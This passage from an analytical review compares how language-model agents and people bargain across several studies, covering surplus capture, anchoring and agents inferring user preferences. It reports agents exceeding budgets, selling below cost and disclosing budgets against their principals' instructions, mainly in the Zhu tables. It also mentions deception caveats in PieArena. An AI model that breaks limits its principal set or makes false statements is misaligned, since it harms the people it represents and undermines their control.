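The L2 distance grows whenever a model uses a tactic more or less often than people do, while the cosine distance compares only the mix of tactics. Suppose people score 0.4 for rapport and 0.2 for reasoning, leaving aside the other six tactics. A model that scores 0.2 and 0.1 has the same mix at half the rate, so its cosine distance is 0 but its L2 distance is 0.22. A model that scores 0.2 and 0.4 reverses the mix, so its cosine distance is 0.20 and its L2 distance is 0.28. The gap for each tactic is also plotted separately.

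Dividing by the number of sentences can make a model look far from people on the L2 distance simply because it writes more. A one-sentence message that builds rapport scores 1 for rapport, while a four-sentence message that does so scores 0.25.

Of the three models tested, Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, was closest to people. A version of Llama 3 trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from them, and it differed most in proposing moves and sharing information. All three had trouble matching people's use of personal thoughts and reassurance. The difference is plainer in the printed messages than in the distances. The models write things like "Let us continue to work together", while the people tease each other, hedge and change their minds.

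The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from rounds after which a player had gained territory. This generally moved the models slightly closer to people. The reported change in cosine distance was 2.2% for the model that started furthest away and 0.7% for Magistral.

### Generous trades and even ones

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* uses a trading game without conversation. The game has chips in two, three or four colours, and each of three players starts with ten of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players take turns offering some chips of one colour for some of another, three times each, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade.

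In the study, 216 people played 144 games, and each kept what they gained in one of their two games as a bonus. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played from the same starting positions, as did a program written for this game. The program estimates what the other players' chips are worth to them from the offers they accept and reject, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

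With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest total surplus possible and GPT-4o achieved 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% and the program 80%. But GPT-4o gave more chips in completed trades, an average of 1.77 for each one it received, compared with 1.04 for people. It also gained less from the successful trades it proposed, an average of $0.44 per trade, compared with $1.21 for people.

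Generous offers can produce the same total. For example, Ana values blue chips at $0.90 each and Ben values them at $0.20. Ana wants five of Ben's blue chips and will pay in green chips.

| Ana gives | Ana's surplus | Ben's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green chips | $2.00 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| 8 green chips | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |

The second offer has GPT-4o's typical ratio, 1.6 to 1. It costs Ana $1.50, but Ben gains the same amount, so the group's total is unchanged. In a group made up entirely of GPT-4o, Ana will soon receive generous offers from others, but she would keep losing money among players who don't make such offers. The experiment didn't test this, because people played only with people and each model only with copies of itself.

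The researchers interpret people's even trades as a sign of fairness. Some participants described their strategy that way, but 112 responses mentioned maximising profit and only 56 mentioned collaboration. People may also have traded one chip for one chip because it is easy to work out and they couldn't see each other's values. Such a trade can still split the gains unevenly, as in the example where Ana gains $2.00 and Ben gains $1.50.

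Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, made one-for-one offers about 90% of the time. They look more human than GPT-4o if judged only by the ratio of chips in their offers, but they gained far less surplus than people because they mostly swapped a single chip for another at almost no profit.

### Where models settle

In the house sales, people tended to meet in the middle. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stronger models would also settle on a common and fair way of dividing the gains. The study covered six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. In one game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60, and each model played both roles 20 times against every model, including itself.

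The models didn't settle on a common split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but poorly as a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well as both, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly as both. In a different game, where one side proposes how to divide a fixed amount and the other can refuse, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 units against GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers describe as asymmetric.

Ríos and colleagues also had models play themselves while widening the bargaining zone from 10 to 90. Sellers did better when the zone was narrow and buyers did better when it was wide. The advantage switched at a width of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They take this as evidence that each model has its own way of valuing the item. Private information could explain part of the pattern, because a seller that can't see the buyer's limit has no reason to raise its price when that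 limit goes up. The buyer then gets most of the extra room.

First offers closely predicted final prices. The researchers put each price on a scale from 0 (the seller's cost) to 1 (the buyer's limit) and found that first offers and final prices had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that strong reasoning doesn't remove anchoring.

These correlations probably overstate anchoring. The opening and final prices are both converted using the cost and the limit, which changed from game to game. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45, whatever the cost and the limit. The opening offer would explain nothing about the final price, yet the converted numbers would still rise and fall together. This problem applies here because the sellers' opening offers did bunch around round numbers such as 50. Oh and colleagues' camera test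 is better evidence of anchoring, since it changed only the opening price.

*The Illusion of Rationality* shows that models bargain differently from each other, and that stronger ones can take more from weaker ones. It had no human participants and relied on game theory and earlier experiments for its description of people settling on even splits, so it can't show how much any model's bargaining differs from people's.

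### Offers that go backwards

The strangest moves in this literature are the reversed concessions in dialogues from BargainArena and AgoraBench. In the camera negotiation described earlier, GPT-4o-mini lowered its offer to $450 after the seller rejected $480, and still bought the camera for $480.

The S-curve can't represent the drop to $450, because a tanh curve only rises or only falls. The fit would treat the drop as noise. Two buyers could therefore have similar fitted curves even if one behaves normally and the other keeps withdrawing its offers.

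It is unclear whether the retreat hurt the buyer. It may have made $480 look attractive by comparison. Or the seller, which was already lowering its price, might have continued to do so anyway, and the buyer could have got the same price, or perhaps a better one, by repeating $480. Rerunning the negotiation many times with a buyer that repeats its offer would distinguish between these explanations.

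With a human seller the same moves would be riskier. Many people would take a withdrawn offer as bad faith and might walk away.

### Is it bad to bargain unlike people?

How people bargain is a poor guide to how they want an agent to bargain for them. In the chip game, people left about 40% of the possible surplus unclaimed, although profit was the aim they mentioned most often. They often turned down trades that would have made them money. An agent that copied them would repeat those mistakes. Many participants would presumably have preferred the program, which bargained nothing like them and gained more.

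Anchoring is a human bias as well as a model one. In the camera market, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average price fell from $444.60 to $422.60 when the buyer made the first offer. A buyer that ignored the seller's opening number would be less human, and its principal would be better off. (Going first isn't a reliable remedy. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $481.40 when the seller opened and $485.60 when it opened itself.)

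The Diplomacy results include a similar case. Models had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts. But when Li and colleagues controlled for how much each player wrote, players who used either tactic more gained slightly less territory. This is only a correlation, and players may reassure each other more when things are going badly. Still, it gives no reason to want more reassurance from an agent that is meant to win.

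A better reason to care about human norms is that people may reject an offer that seems unfair, even if it looks good on paper. The program in the chip game had many of its proposals rejected, which did little harm there but could damage a relationship with a supplier. Some principals will also want the other side treated decently for its own sake. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* recommends checking whether an agent's strategy fits the intentions, risk tolerance and norms of the person it represents. The average behavior of the 216 people who played the chip game doesn't show what that particular person wants.

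Some of the unusual behaviour is plainly bad for the principal and would be a fault even if people did the same. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about $0.30 on average when someone accepted a trade it proposed, despite instructions in its prompt never to propose a trade at a loss.

Nobody has shown that making a model more human-like also makes it a better negotiator, though the two may go together in some settings. Oh and colleagues write as if they do, referring in the introduction to their 2025 paper to guiding models towards "human-like, strategic negotiation". The Diplomacy study came closest to showing a link. It trained models on messages from people who were gaining territory, then measured whether the models sounded more like those people, but it did not have them play full games to see whether they won more often.

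## Do they give away value that belongs to the person they represent?

How much value an agent gives away depends on the benchmark. A buyer that pays $450 for the $400 camera misses out on $50 if the benchmark is the whole bargaining zone. But if this seller would have refused anything below $445, the buyer gave away only $5.

### Benchmarks for lost value

The share of the zone is the easiest benchmark to use, because the experimenters choose both price limits. But pushing for a high share of each deal can lose deals. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business and haggle with suppliers, the agents that kept the most surplus per deal also sometimes held out until the talks collapsed. If only completed deals counted, an agent could score well by making one excellent deal and abandoning the rest.

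Keeping the whole zone is a demanding standard, since few sellers will sell at cost. A fairer standard is what the best possible bargainer would get from the same counterparty. Researchers can calculate this when the counterparty is a program whose rules they know, by finding the best move for every situation in the last round and then working back one round at a time. This also lets them detect over-concession, which means giving up more than the deal required. When the counterparty is another language model, nobody knows for certain what it would have accepted.

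For negotiations between two models, a different benchmark is the game-theoretic equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. It predicts what two ideal bargainers would agree on and how quickly. One side can still get more than the equilibrium predicts if its opponent gives away more than an ideal bargainer would.

When several terms are negotiable, the two sides can also waste value that neither receives. Suppose the camera buyer wants a two-year warranty and the seller offers none. Each year of warranty is worth $40 to the buyer and costs the seller $10. To finish quickly, they split the difference on both price and warranty, agreeing on $450 with a one-year warranty.

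| Terms | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450, one year | $90 | $40 | $130 |
| $465, two years | $115 | $45 | $160 |
| $490, two years | $90 | $70 | $160 |
| $575, two years | $5 | $155 | $160 |

The compromise looks fair but wastes $30, because the second year is worth $30 more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Adding that year and raising the price to $465 leaves both better off. At $490, the buyer does exactly as well as under the compromise, and the seller gains the whole $30.

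Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient when no change to its terms could help one side without hurting the other. Every two-year deal in the table is Pareto-efficient, including the one at $575 that leaves the buyer almost nothing. The distance between a deal and the nearest Pareto-efficient terms therefore measures waste, but not how well an agent served its own principal.

An agent most clearly gives away value when it accepts a deal that leaves the person it represents worse off than no deal would, because it could have walked away.

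### Value created, transferred and destroyed

Liang and Xu designed their supply-chain study to separate wasted value from value transferred between the two sides. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate how many units the buyer will order and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds.

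The quantity determines how much surplus there is, and the payment divides it. The figures below follow from the study's numbers, assuming that demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and that unsold units are worthless.

| Demand | Order | Expected revenue | Production cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 units | $4,561 | $2,400 | $2,161 |
| High | 60 units | $3,595 | $1,800 | $1,795 |
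| Low | 40 units | $2,161 | $1,200 | $961 |
| Low | 60 units | $2,395 | $1,800 | $595 |

An order of 60 units is halfway between the ideal orders for high-demand and low-demand buyers, and it wastes $366 with either kind. Sellers who opened the negotiation proposed 60.5 units on average. In the equilibrium that Liang and Xu use as their benchmark, the seller's opening offer separates the two kinds of buyer. A high-demand buyer accepts it, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the negotiation in the second round.

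The models mostly made up for poor openings by bargaining longer. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. They captured 95.4% of the possible surplus but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. The three strongest models took more rounds than the three weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). Of the 4.6 percentage points lost, 2.9 came from poorly chosen terms in otherwise sensible deals, 1.1 from impasses and 0.6 from contracts that lost one side money.

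The loss is much larger if delay reduces a deal's value. Liang and Xu told both agents in the prompts that a deal would be worth less with each round. At the mildest rate, a deal in the third round was worth 81% of the same deal in the first. With these penalties included, the models captured 66.2% of the possible surplus and the equilibrium 96.4%. But a round between two models takes seconds, so a real principal would lose little from an extra one unless a person had to approve each offer. Liang and Xu call the discounted figure a stress test.

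The loss-making contracts came mainly from two older models that don't reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted or obtained one in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, even though the prompt told both sides to refuse them. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three weakest models that can reason, and zero for the three strongest.

In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, a low-demand buyer that pays $2,500 for 60 units can expect revenue of only $2,395. Sellers made fewer of these mistakes, probably because they only had to multiply the quantity by $30.

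Stronger models therefore destroyed very little value, but they differed a lot in how much they let the other side take. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations in which the strongest model from each of three companies faced the other two in both roles, and all of them ended in a deal.

| Model | Share of surplus kept as buyer | Share kept as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% |
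| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |

The figure for Qwen3-Max as a buyer was calculated from the results of the separate pairings. A firm that used this model to buy would have done reasonably well, but one that used it to sell would have given away almost three-quarters of the gain. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer kept 91.4%. That result alone would overstate the model's skill as a buyer, because much of the buyer's success probably came from facing such a soft seller.

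The principal's bargaining position also affected the outcome less than it should have. A party that can wait should get better terms from one that can't. When the buyer was much more patient than the seller, its equilibrium share of the surplus was about 91%, but the models playing buyer kept 70.9%. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but it got 40.2%. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium, which hurts a principal in a strong position and helps one in a weak position.

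Liang and Xu say that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the models divided the surplus. Its share of the total variation is much smaller, because the four factors in the calculation together explain only about 15% of it. The calculation leaves out which company made the model, although that clearly made a difference.

The equilibrium is also a poor guide to what a principal should want. Gemini-3-Pro deviated from it more than the other two models but kept the most surplus, because it opened aggressively and its opponents conceded. The three strongest models in the study date from late 2025, and their results as buyers and sellers may not carry over to their successors.

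### What the best models leave behind

Zhang and colleagues put each of their 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations with a programmed counterparty, so the differences between models can't be due to some of them drawing easier counterparties. The table compares several models with the best policy the researchers could calculate for negotiating against the program, and with a version of the mechanical rule described earlier that makes smaller concessions, of only 1% of the remaining distance with each offer.

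| Agent | Deal rate | Share of zone per deal | Share of zone, impasses as zero | Share of the best policy's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% | 53% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% | 22% |
| 1% rule | 92.2% | 30% | 27% | 31% |

Even the best models got only about three-quarters of the value the best policy would have. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 lost more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but made up for it by keeping more of the value in the deals it closed. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the 1% rule, which doesn't depend on anything the other side says. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4.7 kept 66% of the zone, slightly less than Opus 4.6.

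These results suggest that the calculated policy keeps roughly 90% of the zone, which would be remarkable against a human opponent. It is possible here because the program can walk away only when the agent's current offer is beyond its limit. A buyer that keeps offering a dollar more than the seller's minimum therefore risks only running out of rounds, whereas a human seller might leave in annoyance. Giving up some of the surplus, as the models did, might therefore be a sensible precaution with people, even though it has no benefit in this experiment.

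Zhang and colleagues also turned the negotiations into a simulated business with fixed costs, resale values and orders of up to 50 units. Over 192 identical scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best mechanical rule. It still missed 29% of the available profit, while GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. GPT-4o-mini walked away too often, from 66% of the negotiations, and nearly a third of the deals it did make lost money.

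The program's messages can be warm, neutral or negative in tone. All 13 models also kept less of the zone when this tone revealed how willing the counterparty was to concede than when the researchers muted it. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues think warm messages led agents to concede too much and pressure made them erratic. The effect shrank for all eleven models that they retested with real products and prices from Amazon, perhaps because a known product price gives an agent something more reliable to go on.

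The researchers gave some agents extra information to find out whether they had trouble reading the opponent or acting on that reading. In one test, the prompt contained the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the program's price limit, urgency and attitude. This closed 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the calculated best policy and 18% of Opus 4.6's. In another test, the prompt revealed the actual values. Opus 4.7 then did slightly better than the calculated policy, which is only an approximation of the best one, and Opus 4.6 closed about 70% of its gap. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved with either kind of information.

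A strong model can therefore use a fact about its opponent when told it outright, but it gets much less from a list of probabilities. This conclusion is tentative, because Zhang and colleagues report other tests in which revealing hidden information closed only a limited part of the gap. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were current in May 2026, and the same companies have since released better ones.

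### Knowing what the other side wants

When only the price is negotiable, an agent that knows the other side's limit can simply offer just enough to be acceptable. With several terms, it has to decide what to trade for what. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with negotiations over a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term, and the researchers drew new weights for every negotiation.

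In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list of what was critical, important or unimportant to the other side. An agent that knows the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should agree to it only in return for something, such as a higher price. Scores range from 0, the agent's walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. The main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each condition.

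| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller information about the buyer improved the buyer's result. The seller's own result fell by 0.044, although a fall of that size could be due to chance. The table may also overstate the buyer's result, because its averages may cover only completed deals, as those in the study's other experiment do. If so, counting each impasse as zero means that the information no longer helps the buyer, whose result stays at about 0.56, while the seller's result falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

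The agents had understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side's weights from its written reasoning, then compared them with the actual weights. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the beliefs of agents with a list were correct, and even agents without one did better than chance.

The failure came in the offers. For each turn, the researchers recorded whether an agent moved towards what it believed the other side wanted. They then checked whether the same offer also improved the terms the agent itself cared about most:

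own gain = average over the agent's top priorities of (preferred direction × change in the offered value)

The preferred direction is +1 if the agent wants more of something and −1 if it wants less. A seller that agrees to a luxury interior has a positive own gain if it also raises the price, but gains nothing if it changes nothing else. When agents made concessions of this kind, their own gain was usually near zero or negative, and it was lowest for the side that had the list.

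When the two sides wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. The sellers conceded too much, since those who gave way on the model or interior got practically the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

The researchers then made both agents state a trade before every offer, naming something to give up and something to demand in return. This didn't help. Among informed agents, impasses rose from 13% to 20%, and the average distance from Pareto-efficient terms barely changed, from 0.053 to 0.058. In one printed exchange, each proposal made sense alone, but neither agent built on the other's. The buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

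Those distances are small on a scale where 1 is an agent's ideal, so the deals wasted little value overall. Sharing preferences reduced the waste from 0.084 to 0.053. The sellers' main problem was that they let buyers take most of the value they created.

The prompts may be partly responsible for the seller's generosity. Every agent's prompt included the line "Making a deal is important!" and advice not to let perfect be the enemy of good. In later turns, the prompts for both sides also included encouragement to converge. Informed agents were given the conflicting advice never to give anything away for free. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test a version without the encouragement to agree, so they can't show how much of the generosity came from the model rather than the prompts.

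A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 produced the same gain for the buyer when only the seller had the list of priorities (0.070), with no increase in impasses. Sellers again conceded without compensation, while buyers became more accommodating than Qwen's had been. Both models are from 2025 and well behind current ones. Claude Opus 4.7 could use an opponent's price limit when it had that information, so a newer model might also do better with a list of priorities. Nobody has run the car negotiations with a newer model.

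### The pull of the first number

Cosentino and colleagues looked at 123 negotiations over sedans and found that the final price closely followed the first price anyone mentioned. It had little to do with how much price mattered to either side.

This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't set the opening prices, so whatever led an agent to open high may also have led it to close high. The camera test by Oh and colleagues avoids this problem because it changed only the opening price. Cutting the asking price by $30 lowered the average final price by $14.80 when Gemini 1.0 Pro was the buyer, by $12.50 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and by $5.40 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. An arbitrary change in the asking price could therefore change the final price by almost half as much.

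It is less clear whether this shows a flaw in the buyers. The seller also started from the lower price and may have ended lower as a result. Since the buyer didn't know what the camera had cost, it could reasonably take a lower asking price as a sign of a lower cost. To isolate any error by the buyer, researchers would need a programmed seller whose limit and concessions stay the same whatever its asking price.

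A buyer can try to avoid the seller's anchor by naming a price first. This saved Gemini 1.0 Pro $35.50 compared with letting the seller open at $550. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the exception mentioned earlier, paid about $4 more when it made the first offer, a difference that could be chance but clearly wasn't a benefit. Opening first helps only if the offer is low and the buyer then defends it. All three models are now several generations old, so the test is better evidence that an opening price can matter than of how much it matters for current agents.

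### Budgets and overpayment

A buyer can also weaken its own position by telling the seller how much money it has, because the seller can use that figure as an anchor. Zhu and colleagues saw this happen in negotiations over electronics, cars and houses. They gave nine models five different budgets for each product, from 80% of the seller's cost to 120% of the retail price. With the largest budget, some buyers paid more than the retail price, even though their prompt included that price. In the conversations the researchers read, the seller often asked about the budget early on. The buyer revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then aimed for that figure. DeepSeek's two models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't overpay in this way, but the other four did to some extent.

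Agents also broke limits their principals had set. Buyers had instructions never to exceed their budget, and sellers had instructions not to sell below cost.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
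| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

The averages understate the risk for someone with little money. No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so all the violations came from the three budgets below it. With equal numbers of negotiations at each budget, Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent in nearly 20% of negotiations at those three. The lowest budget was below the seller's cost, so any sale to a buyer with that budget meant that at least one agent had broken its instructions.

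GPT-4o-mini was the safest buyer in this experiment, but in Liang and Xu's it signed more loss-making contracts than any other model, probably because the arithmetic was harder. The buyer here only had to compare a price with a budget, while the supply-chain buyer had to work out its expected sales under uncertain demand. Staying within a simple limit is therefore weak evidence that an agent will recognise a bad contract. It would be safer to have ordinary software check the final terms before anyone signs, as Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models.

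Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. They interpret this as early settlement, meaning that an agent stops bargaining once the price is within its budget. That may be true, but part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy within that budget without a discount. Comparing only buyers with budgets of 100% and 120% of the retail price would be a better test, because both could afford the product without a discount.

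Sellers with weaker models lost far more than buyers with weaker models, who paid only 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. When DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. Against GPT-3.5 as the seller, it got 17.4%. The researchers put the seller's loss at 14%, but this is a loss of revenue, and the loss of profit could be much larger. For example, one product, a Toyota Camry, has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. At the two average discounts, the seller's profit would fall from about $3,750 to about $715.

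These models were available by mid-2025, and GPT-3.5 is much older. Among the nine, the better bargainers also tended to make fewer of these mistakes. We therefore probably can't infer much about current frontier models from the high violation rates, though the rates may still apply to small models that run on a phone.

### Would a trained negotiator have done better?

A model that falls short of an ideal policy may still negotiate as well as a person would. In PieArena, a 2026 benchmark, frontier agents matched trained business students. This is important evidence against the claim that people always lose value by sending a model instead of a capable person.

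The two findings are compatible because students can leave value behind too, so an agent that matches them may still get only three-quarters of what was available. PieArena also comes with caveats about deception and accuracy. Matching the students' results is worth less to a principal who has to answer for an agent's false statements or can't rely on its calculations.

People may have an advantage in speed. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people bargaining with private information usually agreed with little delay. But those people didn't play against the same models under the same prompts, so the comparison can't show who would have kept more.

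## Do agents know what their own users want, and pursue it?

An agent can bargain skillfully for something its user doesn't want. Experimenters can write a user's wishes into the prompt, but an agent working for a real person has to find out what that person wants.

A user can therefore end up with a poor deal because the agent misunderstood what they want, or because it understood but bargained badly. Asking the user better questions would help with misunderstandings. Better negotiating skills would help only if the agent has understood the user, because otherwise they make it more likely to get the wrong thing.

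Suppose a mystery is worth 1 point to a user, a history book 0.5 and a poetry collection 0. The agent could obtain any of the three.

| Order the agent has in mind | Book it gets | Score on the agent's ranking | Score on the user's ranking | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, history, poetry | Mystery | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| History, mystery, poetry | History | 1 | 0.5 | Misunderstanding |
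| Mystery, history, poetry | History | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bad bargaining |
| History, mystery, poetry | Mystery | 0.5 | 1 | Both, but the errors cancel out |

The user gets the history book in both middle rows, and someone who saw only the result couldn't tell why. In the last row, the user gets the best book because the agent failed to get the one it was trying to get. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the user's ranking as well as the agent's.

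### Ten books and a five-minute chat

Anthropic collected both rankings in Project Swap, which it published in September 2026. Employees in six of its offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read, then each sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch their book and trade with other people's agents. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports 201 participants.

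Participants also ranked ten books themselves. Anthropic describes these lists as a way to score the agents, which based their own rankings on the chat. The agent's ranking matched the person's on 61% of pairs of books. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports instead that participants gave the lists to their agents, which would have left little to misunderstand.

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of books that two rankings put in the same order. If the user ranks three books as mystery, history, poetry and the agent ranks them as history, mystery, poetry, both put the mystery and the history book above the poetry, but they differ on which of those two comes first. They agree on two of the three pairs, so their pairwise agreement is 67%.

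An agent that ordered the books at random would match the user on 50% of pairs on average, however many books there were, because a random order is equally likely to put any two books the right or wrong way round. With three books, for example, the six possible orders match the user on an average of 1.5 of the three pairs.

Ten books make 45 pairs, of which a random ranking gets 22.5 right on average, while 61% agreement means getting about 27.5 right. For a single user, this is hard to tell from luck, since a random ranking gets at least 28 pairs right about 19% of the time. Across some 200 users, luck can't explain it, so the agents learned something from the chats. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

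How good this result is depends on what else the agents could have relied on. If most people at the company would rather read a popular thriller than a tax manual, an agent could beat 50% without talking to anyone. The chat contributed only the improvement over a generic ranking of that kind, which is probably less than 11 points. A score of 100% is also unrealistic, because people asked to rank the same ten books a week later would probably change some of their answers, especially about books they hadn't read.

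Pairwise agreement also gives every pair equal weight. Swapping a user's ninth and tenth choices lowers the score as much as swapping the first and second, although the mistake at the top matters far more to someone who will take home one book. An agent that always knew the user's favourite and guessed the rest would get all 9 pairs that include the favourite right and, on average, half of the other 36, for a score of 60%. An average of 61% could therefore come from agents that know the favourite and nothing else, or from agents that know a little about every book. The first kind would be much more useful as long as no other agent had taken the favourite.

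### What happened on the trading floor

Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. It then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

The agents' instructions made little difference to their results. According to Realtid, half of the agents were told to be ruthless and half to make sure that everyone else also got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, with the more powerful Opus raised scores by 0.12. If the scale runs evenly from a user's tenth choice to the first, one place in the ranking is worth 0.11, so the better model would have gained its user about one place, and ruthlessness about a fifth of a place.

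Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that these scores used the ranking Claude had inferred rather than the one the participant had written down. The 0.12 is therefore Opus's advantage on the inferred ranking, and the benefit to the participant is probably much smaller. A pairwise agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of roughly one-third between the two rankings. If the agent's errors are spread evenly over the list, a gain of 0.12 on the inferred ranking is a gain of only about 0.04 on the participant's own.

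This also explains how the model could matter more than the instructions while missing information mattered more than either. A stronger model makes the agent better at getting what it pursues, but the user receives only part of that improvement when the agent's goal differs from what the user wants.

The cooperative instructions did change the agents' behavior. Loupia reports that cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones. This may have had little effect on the average because such sacrifices were rare to begin with. An agent that knowingly takes a worse book so that a stranger can have a better one is pursuing a second goal, not misunderstanding its user or bargaining badly. Anthropic assigned that goal for the experiment, but in a commercial product it could come from the user or the developer, and a user who never asked for it might object.

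The finding about missing information may not carry over to other kinds of negotiation. People's tastes in books vary a lot, and the participants were giving away something they no longer wanted, so most of the task was finding the right book. A camera buyer who has already chosen a model mainly wants to pay less, and an agent can know that without an interview. But the agent does need to know the most the buyer would pay, which people may find hard to state accurately.

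Giving agents the ranked lists would have solved the problem for these ten books. But nobody will rank every item in a market with hundreds, so the agent has to work out from a few answers how its user would feel about items they never discussed.

### Four copies of one market

The earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used real money. Anthropic ran it in December 2025 and published it the following April. The company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned each interview into a prompt for that person's agent.

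The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They had no formal set of moves like the one in AgoraBench, and they never consulted their users, even before committing to a purchase. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy such agents this way.

The company ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or one that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't know which of the four it was until they had filled in a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants then met to hand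 over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

The mixed markets let Anthropic compare how the same person fared with a stronger agent and with a weaker one. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
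| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

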